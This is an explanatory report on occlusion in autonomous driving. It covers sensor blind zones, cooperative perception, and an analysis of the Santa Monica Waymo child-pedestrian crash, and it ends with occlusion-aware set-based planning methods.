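# Occlusion and Blind Zones in Autonomous Driving: When Unseen Areas Are Dangerous and How Shared Sensing Can Fill Them

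## What a blind zone is and how vehicles sense and share their surroundings

An automated vehicle detects its surroundings with sensors mounted on its body. With few exceptions, these sensors need a clear line of sight, so a person behind a truck, round the corner of a building or just over the brow of a hill does not appear in the data. Occlusion is the blocking of a sensor's line of sight by an object, a building or the road itself. Researchers call the vehicle whose view they are discussing the ego vehicle, and its blind zone is the part of the surroundings that its own sensors cannot observe at a given moment. Engineers address the problem by writing driving software that allows for people it cannot detect, and by linking vehicles by radio so that one can report what another is missing.

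### Line of sight

*Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, depicts a white hatchback approaching a parked food truck while a child runs into the street on the far side. The hatchback's camera can't see the child because the truck blocks the light. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, but the pulses bounce off the truck, so the lidar captures the truck's outline accurately and detects nothing beyond it. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves, which the truck's metal body also reflects.

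Carrying all three sensors doesn't prevent blind zones, because they are mounted a metre or two apart on the same car and a truck hides the child from nearly all of them at once. Combining them does help a great deal with other problems. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), credits lidar with precise three-dimensional geometry, cameras with reading signs and traffic lights, and radar with tracking velocity through rain, fog or dust. The sensor set that Waymo (2024) announced has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, with overlapping coverage out to 500 metres, but longer range doesn't help when a truck hides a child who may be only 20 metres away.

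Occlusion differs from two other reasons a vehicle's sensors can miss something. A car 600 metres up an open road is beyond their range, and a stronger sensor or a few seconds of driving will bring it within range. A traffic cone right beside the bumper may fall outside every sensor's field of view (the angles it covers), and an extra sensor pointed at the ground would detect it. An occluded road user is within range and within the field of view, but something blocks the line of sight. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows both range and occlusion problems at one intersection, where a building hides pedestrians on the ego vehicle's right and a car on the opposite side is too far away to detect.

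*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the blind zone as the hidden region H = M \ (O ∪ V), where M is the mapped area, O is the space that objects occupy, and V is the space visible from the vehicle. Because V depends on the positions of both the vehicle and the objects, the hidden region changes as the vehicle or the traffic around it moves.

The view into the space in front of the truck can open up slowly as the hatchback approaches. Suppose the hatchback's sensor travels along a line 2 metres to the left of the truck's side, and the child is 1 metre beyond the truck's front bumper. When the sensor is 20 metres short of the bumper, the sight line past the truck's corner reaches only 10 centimetres in front of the truck at the child's position. At 5 metres it reaches 40 centimetres. For most of the approach, then, the child is visible only when about to step out.

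Some sensors can detect objects outside their direct line of sight. Radar waves can bounce off a parked car or a wall, reach a hidden pedestrian and return the same way, but a raw radar reading ignores the bounce and puts the pedestrian in the wrong place. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, correct for this by finding the parked cars in a camera image, estimating their distance, refining that estimate with radar, and then mirroring each moving radar point across the surface it must have hit. They tested the method on real urban roads. It needs a suitable reflecting surface and a good estimate of where that surface is. The echoes are also faint, as Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026) note in *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*. They detected the motion of a person walking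 out of sight by adding a panel that steers the radar beam into the hidden area, so their approach requires a panel to be installed at the site. Sound travels around corners more readily. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars' external microphones often pick up a siren, and its direction, before the emergency vehicle comes into view, but a siren can't reveal other hidden hazards, such as a running child.

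### Blind zones of the car and blind zones of the street

The vehicle's own body creates some blind zones, and these have grown in recent decades. *Longitudinal analysis of forward blind zone changes in popular vehicle models (1997-2023)* measures how much of the ground within 10 metres ahead the driver can see in six top-selling models. An average driver needs about that distance to stop from 10 miles per hour. Visibility fell in all six models, by up to 58% in the SUVs and by 7% to 19% in the others. The Honda CR-V had the largest drop, according to Claims Journal (2025), from 68% of that area visible in a 1997 model to 28% in a 2022 model, because the hood, the mirrors and the pillars beside the windshield all block more of it.

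Sensors on a car's roof and corners avoid the windshield pillars that block a driver's view, but they have other weaknesses. *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering* (2025) lists several: a sensor may miss a very close obstacle or misjudge its distance; dirt or damage may block a sensor; and in a tight turn, the side of the vehicle may swing into space that no sensor has checked. The paper's remedy is to keep a map of unchecked ground and forbid any path that crosses it, which works because the designer knows the sensor layout in advance.

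Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, distinguish "static" occlusions, which the vehicle's own structure causes, from "dynamic" ones, which other road users cause. They judge that combining several onboard sensors can reduce static occlusions, but that such systems still fail in dense traffic. Dynamic occlusions are also hard to anticipate, since nobody knows in advance where a truck will stop. Buildings and hills fall somewhere between the two types. They don't move, so a detailed map can warn the vehicle of a blind corner before it arrives, but onboard sensors can't see through them. Maps are less reliable for parked cars, which may have arrived since the map was made. Kim and colleagues add that human drivers slow down instinctively at a corner but often keep their speed on a straight road lined with parked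 cars, where the view ahead looks clear.

On a hill, the road itself can block a vehicle's sensors. In a test scenario in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the usable sensor range shrinks from 50 metres to 15 as the vehicle nears a crest. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so a 15-metre range covers only about the next second of driving.

### How a missed detection travels through the software

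The classic driving system is a chain of separate parts. Detection turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and size. Tracking links the detections over time, which gives each object an identity and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path that stays clear of those predicted positions, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this arrangement is attractive because each part has a clear job and fails in ways that engineers can trace, but that the links between the parts are brittle because each part may discard information that the next one needs.

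Each stage of the chain often passes very little information to the next. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes typical interfaces that carry a few descriptors per object, such as position, velocity and acceleration. The child behind the food truck has no entry in the object list, so the tracker has nothing to follow, the predictor makes no forecast, and the planner finds no conflict on the path past the truck. Worst of all, a bare list of objects is identical whether a patch of road is empty or unobserved.

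Later stages can do little about this. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) states that a tracker cannot repair missed detections. It can help when an object was in view before it vanished. If the child had walked behind the truck in plain sight of the hatchback, a tracker could have briefly kept an estimated position. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

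*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) traces the industry's move from separate modules towards "end-to-end" systems, neural networks trained as a whole on the driving task. These systems only partly solve the problem of occlusion. Most still build an internal model of the scene, as Guan and colleagues stress. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network component merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and "embeddings", strings of numbers that hold richer detail than a list of boxes. Another component uses both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate layer checks before the car follows it. Embeddings can preserve faint clues that a list of boxes would lose, such as feet under a truck, headlight glow on a wall, or another driver braking for no obvious reason. But if no sensor has picked up any trace of a child,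 the embeddings won't contain one either. The network may have learned from experience to slow down near food trucks, which is useful but doesn't help it detect a particular hidden child.

Speed of reaction has the same limit, because a vehicle can't start reacting to a hidden object until it comes into view. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that milliseconds matter in the component that merges sensor data, giving the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

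### Grids, boxes and average precision

Driving software usually stores the scene as a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above and divided into cells that hold sensor features. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so their readings are easy to place in the right cells. A camera image is flat, so the software must first estimate how far away each part of the scene is. *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Unger, Gosala and colleagues, 2023) explains a common method, in which the network assigns each image feature a set of probabilities over possible distances, spreads the feature along its line of sight in those proportions, and then collapses the result onto the ground.

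Choosing a cell size means trading detail against speed. A common choice in the work the chapter reviews is a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, which covers 100 by 100 metres. A person fills less than one of these cells, and the chapter calls this resolution too coarse for city driving. Another design uses 768 by 704 cells of 7.5 centimetres, more than thirteen times as many, and runs more slowly as a result.

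The grid helps with blind zones because it includes cells for the ground behind the food truck, even when no sensor reaches them. The software can mark those cells as unknown, and Unger and colleagues mention networks that learn to output a probability of occlusion along with their other results. A list of objects can't record this information. A shared ground map is also well suited to merging data from several vehicles, as well as from several sensors. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for using the grid.

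Researchers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws with the true ones. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. If the detector places a box of the right size 1 metre too far forward, the two boxes share 6 square metres out of a combined 10, a score of 0.6. If it places the box 1 metre too far to the side, they share 4 out of 12, a score of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first box counts as a correct detection. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses common thresholds of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

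Average precision, or AP, then sums up the detector's whole performance. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Imagine four pedestrians near the food truck, one of them the hidden child, and a detector that reports four boxes, which the scorer ranks by the detector's confidence in them:

| Rank | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
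|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

For each level of recall, the scorer takes the best precision available at that level or above, then averages these values. Here precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall scale, 0.75 over the next quarter, and zero over the last quarter, because the detector never finds the child. The AP is 0.69. If an outside source added a correct detection of the child as the fifth detection, the AP would rise to 0.90. AP50 is the same score with the overlap threshold set at 0.5, and many papers print it as a percentage.

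The score would still be 0.69 if the detector had found the child and instead missed an adult waiting safely on the far sidewalk. Wang and colleagues object to AP as a measure of safety because it penalises every miss equally, regardless of the danger.

### Borrowing another vehicle's view

A connected vehicle exchanges data with others nearby by radio. A roadside unit is a fixed installation, often at an intersection, with a radio and in many cases its own cameras or lidar. The links between them are called V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything". Cooperative perception is the sharing of sensor information over these links, which gives each participant information about areas its own sensors can't reach. Wan and colleagues prefer the term "collaborative", and others write "collective". In the food-truck scene, a blue connected car has a clear view of the child and sends the child's movement to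 the white hatchback, which slows before its own sensors have detected anyone. The blue car can send anything from raw sensor data to a short list of objects. In either case, the hatchback has to convert the data to its own position and heading to place the child in the right cell of its grid.

Tests on recordings from real roads suggest that an extra viewpoint improves detection. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, used data from intersections that one vehicle and one roadside unit had observed together. Adding the roadside view raised AP50, a measure of detection accuracy, from 68.5 to 75.6 for cars. This improvement does not establish whether the added view prevents collisions.

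Vehicles that can share data are also scarce. Zhao and colleagues cite a measurement on a large real-world corridor where connected vehicles made up about 6% of traffic. Roadside units may fill some of the gap. The US national plan's target is to equip one in four intersections with traffic lights across the country's 75 largest metropolitan areas for V2X by 2028. Even so, *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* warns that radio links will not resolve every occlusion, and a car alone on a street of parked vans has no source of shared data.

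### Which unseen areas matter, and what a vehicle can learn in time

Most blind zones on a city street have no bearing on what a car does next. A blind zone is risky if it could hide a road user who might conflict with the car's intended path. The space behind a food truck qualifies because someone there could step into the road, unlike the yard behind a row of houses. Finding the risky zones is the first half of the problem. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner that treats every hidden space as occupied may crawl or freeze in dense traffic. The paper instead ranks hidden road users by how much information about each one would change the vehicle's plan. Its method relies on recorded scenes in which people have already labelled the hidden road users, and these labels aren't available to a car on the road.

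The other half is what the vehicle can learn about a risky blind zone before it has to act. Suppose the hatchback is travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres from the point where the child will cross. Firm braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops it in 12 metres. That leaves 8 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, for the blue car to detect the child and send the message, and for the hatchback to receive it, place the child on its own grid and begin to brake. At 30 km/h, they would have 1.9 seconds.

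## How hidden road users lead to crashes

The hatchback passing the food truck is in its own lane, and the danger comes from a child who steps into that lane. In an unprotected left turn, the ego vehicle moves into someone else's path. In countries that drive on the right, it crosses oncoming traffic that no signal phase has stopped, and the driver or the software has to judge from the visible part of the road whether there is time to cross. Both patterns appear in the crash reports of driverless cars.

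### Turning left past a truck

An ego vehicle and a truck face each other across a junction, each waiting in a left-turn lane. From the ego vehicle's position, the lane that carries oncoming traffic straight through is behind the truck.

Suppose the ego vehicle needs 5 seconds to clear the junction. Oncoming cars at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travel 75 metres in that time, so the ego vehicle needs to see 75 metres of empty lane before it sets off. If the truck cuts the view to 40 metres, a car just out of view arrives in 2.7 seconds, when the turn is about half complete. If oncoming cars travel at 20 metres per second, the ego vehicle needs to see 100 metres of empty lane, and a car just beyond a 40-metre view arrives in 2 seconds.

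Even then, the oncoming driver may still brake in time, but the ego vehicle is relying on that driver's reactions and tyre grip. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 15 metres per second in about 37 metres, just short of the turning vehicle. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the same driver needs 45 metres and hits the turning vehicle at about 25 km/h.

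Small changes in position alter the view a great deal. Say the truck is 2.5 metres wide and stands directly opposite, its front 14 metres from the ego vehicle's sensor, and the middle of the through lane is 3.5 metres to the sensor's left. The sight line past the truck's corner reaches the middle of that lane 39 metres ahead. Creeping straight forward makes things worse: at 10 metres from the truck, the view shrinks to 28 metres. Moving the sensor 75 centimetres to the left, at the original distance, stretches it to 77 metres. A sensor on the car's left front corner can therefore be worth far more in this turn than one in the middle of the roof. (These distances run from the sensor. The paths cross a few metres further on, so the usable view is slightly shorter.)

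The turn is also difficult to control. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, list 21 behaviours that an automated vehicle must be able to perform. They rank the unprotected left turn as the most complex of the city behaviours that require steering and speed control at once. They offer the list as an illustration, and the ranking rests on engineering judgement rather than crash counts.

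### A bus, a delivery truck and an SUV

Waymo reported three collisions at intersections in 2023 and 2024 in which another vehicle blocked the view, according to *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. In October 2023, in San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a passenger car that a city bus had hidden. In February 2024, in the same city, another struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. The third collision happened in Phoenix in April 2024, when an SUV that had stopped in the next lane before the intersection hid a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. The reports mention only minor injuries.

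The Phoenix collision also involved a left turn, but the driverless Waymo car was going straight and someone else was turning. Lines of sight run both ways, so the SUV probably hid the Waymo car from the turning driver too. If so, neither could react until both were close to where their paths crossed.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* notes that the reports assign no blame, and argues that the situations were evidently hard for both humans and machines, since neither avoided a collision. That inference is shaky because two careless drivers can collide at an easy junction, and the reports don't show how cautiously either party approached.

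The same paper cites Apple's 2023 report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which describes 11 times a safety driver had to take over a test car because something blocked its sensors' view. These were takeovers, not crashes, and the report's wording could refer to dirt on a sensor as well as a parked van.

### Stepping out from behind a vehicle

A vehicle turning left can usually wait until a truck blocking its view moves, but a vehicle driving along a street lined with parked cars has to choose its speed and its distance from the cars before anyone appears.

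A car has more time to react to someone emerging from behind a parked vehicle if it leaves more space when passing. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van at 3 metres per second, and a car is passing the van with 1 metre to spare. The child enters the car's path a third of a second after clearing the van's side, and at 30 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. The time doubles if the car leaves 2 metres or the child moves at half the speed. Sometimes the hidden person is inside the parked vehicle. On 17 January 2026, a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door that a driver had just opened into its path. Zoox called the contact unavoidable.

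### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's opening notice (2026), the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. The crash happened within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

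Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked hard, from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h), before hitting her. She stood up immediately and walked to the sidewalk. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

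A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from a school security camera and from the car. Five vehicles had queued at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth, went to the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The account differs from the regulator's notice in saying that the SUV was waiting in traffic, not double-parked, which means that software that slowed only for parked cars would not have slowed for it.

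The NTSB also places the contact near the car's right headlight. The child had come from the car's left, so she had almost crossed its path when it hit her. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

### How much did speed matter?

The reported speeds allow a rough calculation of what a slower approach would have changed. For a car that brakes at a constant rate,

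v0² − v1² = 2ad

where v0 is the speed when braking begins, v1 is the speed at contact, a is the braking rate and d is the distance between the two points. With the speeds in miles per hour, 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began braking at the same place from just under 16 mph would have stopped as it reached the child.

Starting about 1 mph slower takes 6 mph off the speed at the end because a braking car loses the most speed over the last stretch. As the car slows, it takes longer to cover each metre, so the brakes have more time to act.

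The calculation assumes constant and equally hard braking, contact at exactly 6 mph, and the same movement by the child. Waymo gave the contact speed as "under 6 mph". If it was 5 mph, the threshold rises slightly, to 16.2 mph. A slower car would also have reached the crossing point later, when the child might already have cleared it. But a car that had driven the whole street more slowly would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

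### The comparison with an attentive human

Waymo argues that the crash shows the benefit of its technology. Its statement cites a peer-reviewed model, which estimates that an alert human driver in the same situation would have hit at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph, so the difference matters for injuries. But the statement leaves out the model's inputs for this crash, so outsiders can't rerun the model.

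If the car and the human brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the same equation gives a braking distance before contact of 3.2 metres for the Waymo car and 1.2 metres for the modelled human. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. On these assumptions, Waymo is in effect claiming that its car started braking that much sooner than an attentive person would have.

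In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman does not dispute that the car reacted quickly, but he objects that the benchmark, which he takes to be Waymo's NIEON model, starts only once the other person is in view. The model represents a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It tests whether that driver would avoid a crash from that point on, and leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. Koopman considers a child appearing between stopped vehicles at school drop-off an ordinary event, and thinks a careful and competent driver would have prepared for it.

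He made the same point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), saying that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records. He added that a careful driver might have taken a different route.

Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco defends Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in a school zone, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder. The table extends the calculation to both arguments. All rows except the first two are estimates based on the assumptions above. The modelled human brakes a quarter of a second later than the Waymo car.

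| Approach speed | Who is reacting | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Waymo car | under 6 mph (reported) |
| 17 mph | Modelled human | about 14 mph (Waymo's model) |
| Just under 16 mph | Waymo car | stops in time |
| Just under 12 mph | Modelled human | stops in time |
| 25 mph | Waymo car | about 19 mph |
| 25 mph | Modelled human | nearly 25 mph |

Riggs is right about drivers who travel at the 25-mph limit, because they would have hit the child far harder. The fourth row supports Koopman, because a person with slower reactions who had cut their speed to just under 12 mph would not have hit her. Whether Waymo's car did well enough therefore depends on which human driver it has to match, and a model that starts both drivers at 17 mph can't be used to decide that. Under Koopman's standard, though, a car that crawls past every line of stopped traffic will hold up everyone behind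 it.

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. The footage could show whether there was any earlier sign of her, such as a door opening in the queue or a head visible through a window. If there was, the car may have been able to start reacting before she emerged.

### The state of the investigation

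NHTSA is examining a question close to Koopman's, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency also plans to look at how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they obey speed limits, and at what the car did after the impact. Its notice lists an estimated 3,067 vehicles, all running Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

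Neither federal body appears to have published a finding by early December 2026. In its preliminary report on 3 March, the NTSB said every aspect of the crash was still under investigation. On 9 November, a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the regulator's January investigation but gave no outcome.

That report mainly covered a new NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator wants to know why cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix that Waymo said it had completed in November 2025. Most of the violations came after the fix. The school bus rule requires the kind of caution that Koopman wants. A bus can hide children who are crossing in front of it, so drivers must stop for its flashing red lights whether or not they can see a child. In one case in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car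 stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Riggs, who has looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that the cars were not entirely at fault in all of them.

### What crash statistics and reports leave out

In broad crash statistics, Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. Harvey (2025) reports in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* that intersections account for 27% of fatal crashes and that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers over 56 million miles. Over more than 220 million miles in five cities, up to March 2026, they had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on comparable roads (Quartz, 2026). The research behind these later figures was peer-reviewed, though the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

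None of these numbers separates out crashes with a blocked view or crashes during left turns. The 27% covers every kind of fatal intersection crash, including those where a driver ran a red light when nothing blocked the view. A low total also doesn't show how much of the remaining risk comes from blind zones. A fleet could hit very few pedestrians, even if most of those it hit had stepped out from behind something.

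Individual crash reports don't easily fill the gap. An NHTSA standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's filing on the Santa Monica crash. The filing's data fields record clear weather, a car proceeding straight and a speed of 6 mph, which matches the car's speed at contact, not its approach speed. The SUV that blocked the car's view appears only in the written narrative, so sorting records by their data fields would not reveal the occlusion. Counting occlusion crashes therefore requires reading the narratives, and the count will miss any crash whose narrative leaves out the blocked view.

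The company involved writes the crash report and may correct it later. Platform Aeronaut warns that involvement in a crash does not establish fault. It does not establish cause either. To conclude that a blind zone caused a crash, an investigator has to work out what would have happened with a clear view. That requires knowing when the other person first became detectable, how fast the car was going by then, and whether its planning software had allowed for people hidden from its sensors. The Santa Monica filing contains none of this information, but the car's video and software logs, which investigators can request, may contain much of it.

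Crash reports also leave out near misses, such as when a child runs out from behind an SUV and an approaching car stops a metre short. Without a count of these, nobody can calculate how often a hidden pedestrian leads to a crash, or whether a driverless car that slows down early has fewer near misses than one that relies on braking after the pedestrian appears.

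## Planning for the worst case in unseen areas

Koopman's careful driver slows down before a child appears. To do the same, software needs a rule for how much to slow down, and set-based planning provides one. The planner assumes that every risky blind zone contains a phantom road user, which is a hypothetical car, cyclist or pedestrian. It considers every movement the phantom could make within physics and traffic law, and lets the ego vehicle proceed only while it can still avoid a collision in every case.

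*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a planner that follows its intended path only as long as it can prove that the path is safe. The paper contrasts this with the usual approach, in which many planners follow the intended path until they detect a notable risk, by which time a collision may be inevitable.

### From the edge of the view to a fallback plan

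The method starts with a map of the lanes and the outline of the area the sensors can see. Wherever that outline crosses a lane, a hidden vehicle could drive into view. The software discards crossing points that can't matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the ego vehicle's route, lanes whose traffic must give way, and lanes that lead out of the visible area. Keeping a harmless point by mistake only adds computing time.

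The planner places one phantom at each remaining cut. Because a hidden car's speed is unknown, the phantom covers a range of speeds from a standstill to 110% of the speed limit, as well as a range of headings and any position along the cut. One phantom represents every car that could be there, so the software doesn't need to simulate thousands of random ones.

The planner then computes the phantom's reachable set, which is all the positions it could occupy at each future moment. A car that starts at speed v and can accelerate or brake at up to a in any direction must, after t seconds, be inside a circle whose centre has moved vt and whose radius is ½at². Suppose the road has a 14 m/s limit, the phantom's speed lies between 0 and 15.4 m/s, and a is 10 m/s². After one second, the circles reach up to 20.4 metres past the cut. But the phantom may not exceed 15.4 m/s, so a separate limit keeps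 it within 15.4 metres along the lane. Every permitted movement satisfies both limits, so the planner can safely use only the area where they overlap.

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extend the method to more kinds of road user. By default, they assume that hidden pedestrians move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, cyclists ride at up to 12 m/s, and vehicles exceed the speed limit by up to 20%. The method also places stationary phantoms in the ego vehicle's lane, just beyond its view. The planner then shrinks the predicted sets by assuming that other vehicles follow traffic law, so they don't reverse, don't cut in too close and respect the right of way.

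A candidate plan has two parts. In Orzechowski and colleagues' version, the first is the next 0.1 seconds of intended driving, and the second is a fallback that brings the car to a safe state, such as a full stop. The software checks both parts for overlap with the reachable sets at each moment. If there is none, the car drives the first 0.1 seconds and the process repeats. Otherwise, the software tries slower plans, and if none passes, the car follows the fallback verified one step earlier. The car always has a verified fallback, provided that it starts in a safe state and the phantoms cover everyone who could be in the unseen areas.

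The gentler the fallback braking, the more cautiously the car has to drive. Orzechowski and colleagues chose a deceleration of 4 m/s², which stops a car from 9 m/s in 2.25 seconds. In that time, a phantom at 15.4 m/s covers 35 metres. At 2 m/s², stopping takes twice as long and the phantom covers 69 metres, so the car has to see much more empty road before it can go.

The planner was tested in simulation, with perfect sensors that reach 50 metres. At one T-junction, a container hides the main road until the car is about 2 metres from joining it. Without phantoms, the car keeps its speed for 2.1 seconds, detects another vehicle and brakes as hard as it can, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacts. With phantoms, it slows early and gives way. If the main road had been empty, the car would still have slowed to about 2.4 m/s, a fast walking pace, before it could see far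 enough to continue.

### Forty metres of empty lane

The same reasoning applies when the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left past a truck and can see 40 metres of empty oncoming lane. If the speed limit is 15 m/s and the planner allows for 20% speeding, a hidden car could be travelling at 18 m/s. If that car is just beyond the visible stretch, it will arrive in 40/18 = 2.2 seconds. A 5-second turn fails the check because it would need 90 metres of visibly empty lane.

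Orzechowski and colleagues note that stopping is no longer a safe fallback once a turning car is crossing another lane, because it would block the traffic it was meant to avoid. The edge of the oncoming lane is therefore the last place where the car can change its plan. Suppose it waits there and must travel 8 metres before its rear bumper is clear. From a standstill, at 2 m/s², that takes 2.8 seconds and requires 51 metres of view, so 40 metres is still too little. Moving a little to the left can make up the difference. If that extends the view to 77 metres, as in the earlier example, the car has at least 4.3 seconds.

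### Remembering what was empty

Both of these planners place their phantoms using only the current view. If a truck drives past and hides a lane that was visible a moment ago, they place phantom cars right behind the truck, although no real car could have got there in time. In one of Orzechowski and colleagues' simulations, the ego vehicle slowed more than necessary for this reason.

Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Foresee the Unseen*, give the planner a memory. Their software keeps a running record of where a hidden road user could be. Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Share the Unseen*, set out the update, which amounts to

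H(now) = R(H(before), Δt) \ F(now)

Here H is the part of the blind zone that could contain a road user, R is everywhere a road user could reach from there in the time Δt since the last update, and F is the area the sensors now see is free. At each update, the software expands the old H by every permitted movement, then removes F. At the start, when there is no old H, H covers every lane and footpath outside the sensors' view.

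Suppose the ego vehicle sees 60 metres of empty lane, and then a truck hides all of it. After one second, a car entering from the far end at 18 m/s could have covered 18 metres, so the nearest 42 metres must still be empty. Only the nearest 24 metres are certain to be empty after two seconds, and none of the lane is after 3.3 seconds. The vehicle can rely on an earlier view of an empty footpath for longer, because a pedestrian limited to 2 m/s needs 5 seconds to cover 10 metres.

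The method treats hidden road users as points, so an unexpected shape or orientation can't cause it to miss one. However, it also guards against road users smaller than any real one.

In a simulated left turn, a building hid one road, and a passing car briefly hid part of it too. Without memory, the ego vehicle stopped and was still waiting at 4 seconds, after the other car had gone. With memory, the software had ruled out traffic hidden behind the passing car by 2.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle only had to slow down until it could see past the building. Adding radio reports from a roadside sensor removed that delay too.

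*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller, 2021) compares this kind of memory to that of human drivers, who watch how their view changes as they move forward. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) applies the same update to grid cells, which makes the reachable sets easier to compute but slightly too large.

How much remembering earlier sensor frames helps varies by scene. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) sample possible hidden road users and keep one only if it could have reached its position without crossing space the sensors had seen to be empty. In eight scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data, lengthening the memory from 1 to 20 frames removed 18% of the possibilities on average. The reduction was 35% in one scene and under 5% in another,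 where the same areas had stayed hidden throughout. Pedestrians were slightly easier to rule out than vehicles because they can't have come from as far away.

### Hoping and preparing

Besides remembering what the car has already seen, a planner can allow for what it will see next. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, criticize earlier planners with safety guarantees for having to avoid the whole reachable set of every hidden object, even when they steer towards a better view. They instead treat the encounter as a game in which the hidden road user may make the worst possible move, but the car can respond.

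In six of their eight scenes, Tan and colleagues found a hidden vehicle that could legally drive into the ego vehicle's original path. In all six, their software also found a way for the ego vehicle to avoid it, though with less progress or comfort. Their search tries a limited number of movements, so it can't prove that nothing worse is possible.

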